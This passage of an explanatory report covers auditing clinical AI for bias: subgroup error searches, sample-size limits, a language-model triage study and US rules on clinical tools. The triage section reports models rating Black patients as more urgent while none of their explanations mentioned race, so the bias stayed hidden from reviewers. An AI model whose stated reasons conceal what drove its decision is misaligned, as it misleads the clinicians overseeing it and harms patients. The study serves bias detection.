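2. Shuffle the predictions and outcomes among the patients 500 times, keeping each prediction with its outcome. This shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.
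3. Do the same for every other characteristic. If any of them beats chance, after a correction for how many there are, split the patients on the one with the strongest evidence.
4. Repeat the search within each of the two new groups, up to five levels deep.

The method can also allow for the effect of treatment on apparent errors, by estimating what would have happened to treated patients without it.

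In simulations with 1,000 patients, the method detected a large planted error 94% of the time and raised a false alarm in about 5% of simulations with no error. Small errors were much harder to trace, and the method identified the characteristics responsible in only 6% of those simulations.

Neher and Wolfson then tried it on six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from 30,510 patients in a trial from the early 1990s. The models had similar AUCs, from about 0.78 to 0.82, but the trees found groups for which their predictions were wrong. One model substantially underestimated deaths among 5,013 patients with a combination of characteristics that few auditors would have thought to check: treatment outside the United States, a long delay in treatment and no earlier cardiovascular disease.

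A search for differences in sensitivity also found different groups from a search for differences in calibration. The results are best treated as leads, because a search through many combinations will find some that look bad by chance. The researchers checked their results on patients they had set aside, and found that results were more stable when they ignored groups of fewer than 50.

### Why small groups make audits uncertain

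Even 50 patients are far too few to measure a miss rate, because the rate is calculated only from patients who have the disease. Suppose a hospital finds that a model missed 6 of 30 ill Black patients. The measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 39%. To estimate it to within 5 percentage points, the hospital would need about 250 ill Black patients. If 5% of patients have the disease, that would require records from about 5,000 Black patients.

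A real gap can go undetected. Lotfinia and colleagues added random noise to the scores of the smallest racial group in their test data, which typically created an AUC gap of about 0.08. Their test detected this gap 64% of the time, but detected a gap of about 0.04 only 25% of the time.

It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and find a gap that doesn't exist. The same team shuffled race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance. When they counted every X-ray as if it came from a different person, 52% of the tests still found a "significant" racial gap in false alarms. When they kept each patient's X-rays together, 5% did, as expected. A hospital that counts images instead of patients could spend a lot of money trying to fix such a gap.

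Hospitals could pool their results to get larger samples, but they don't always record the same groups. Askari and Golnari note that the Stanford race labels include Hispanic patients in the other racial groups, whereas MIMIC-CXR lists them separately.

### Language models in emergency triage

Some biases hardly show up when an audit compares accuracy between groups. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested language models on triage, the decision about how urgently an emergency patient needs care. They took 120 real cases and wrote several versions of each, identical except for the patient's race. This test is easy with text but not with an X-ray, because nobody can change only the patient's race in the image.

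In each run, five copies of the same model rated a case from 1 (most urgent) to 5, exchanged answers over two rounds and produced a joint decision. The experiment covered five models and four patterns of communication, with three runs of each combination. In 57 of the 60 runs, the average rating was more urgent when the text described the patient as Black than when it described the same patient as white, and in the other three there was no difference.

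The direction of the gap was very consistent, but the 60 runs were not independent because they all used the same 120 cases. The gap was also small, with an average for each combination of between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving 6 of the 120 patients up by one level. Accuracy was a bigger problem, since individual copies of the models gave the correct level only 35% to 44% of the time.

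The bias also ran in the opposite direction to the underdiagnosis in chest X-ray studies, since it raised urgency ratings for Black patients. Because the models tended to underrate urgency, this brought most models' ratings for Black patients slightly closer to the correct ones. Wang and colleagues still count it as a harm, because emergency departments have limited staff and a patient's place in the queue should depend on their condition. That seems right, though we can't tell from the study whether any patient would have been better or worse off.

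The obvious fixes mostly failed to narrow the gap. At the final step, adding an instruction to be fair or deleting every mention of race changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because the earlier ratings already contained the bias. Prompting every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. When the team had two of the models explain their ratings, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race, so a doctor reading them would have found nothing wrong.

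Leaving race out of the text from the start necessarily removed the gap and hardly changed accuracy. The team proposes giving each copy a different version of the patient, so that the differences partly cancel out. This narrowed the gap between copies by 67% to 94% when every copy received all the others' answers, but it failed when each copy received only the previous one's. Omitting race is simpler, although real notes may contain other clues to it. These research tests used models that can run on a hospital's own computers, and stronger models may behave differently.

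### What the law requires

The main US rule on bias in clinical tools is in the federal regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024). It implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes, and was still in force after amendments to the health regulations in July 2026.

The rule requires hospitals and other organisations it covers to make reasonable efforts to identify patient care tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. HHS, the US health department, explains in a letter that the rule doesn't prescribe particular steps for identifying the risk. According to the law firm McDermott's guide, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the rule also sets no schedule for testing and doesn't cover tools for tasks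 such as scheduling and staffing.

The wording fits clinical equations better than image models. The duty to identify tools clearly covers a kidney equation that takes race as an input. It may not cover a chest X-ray model that receives only the image, even if the model can infer race from it. The general ban on discrimination still applies to a hospital that uses such a model.

Federal policy is also moving away from judging practices by their effects. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new HHS rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The rule ends the use of "disparate impact", which treats a practice as discriminatory because it harms one group more, even if nobody intended the harm. This matters for clinical models because most of their performance gaps are unintended. The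 duty to check clinical tools comes from a different law, and it is not yet clear how the rule will affect that duty.

An earlier HHS rule required makers of certified health record software to give hospitals information for evaluating AI tools. HHS eased its certification requirements in October 2026, though Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the changes were much smaller than the overhaul the agency had proposed. Hospitals that rely on this information should check what their supplier still has to provide.

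As of 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require developers to test clinical AI on data from an outside hospital and relied instead on the developers' own assessments, according to Yang and colleagues. They argue that regulators should pay more attention to how models perform in use, including whether gaps between patient groups widen over time. The European Union's AI Act will place extra duties on high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, but lawmakers have postponed those duties.
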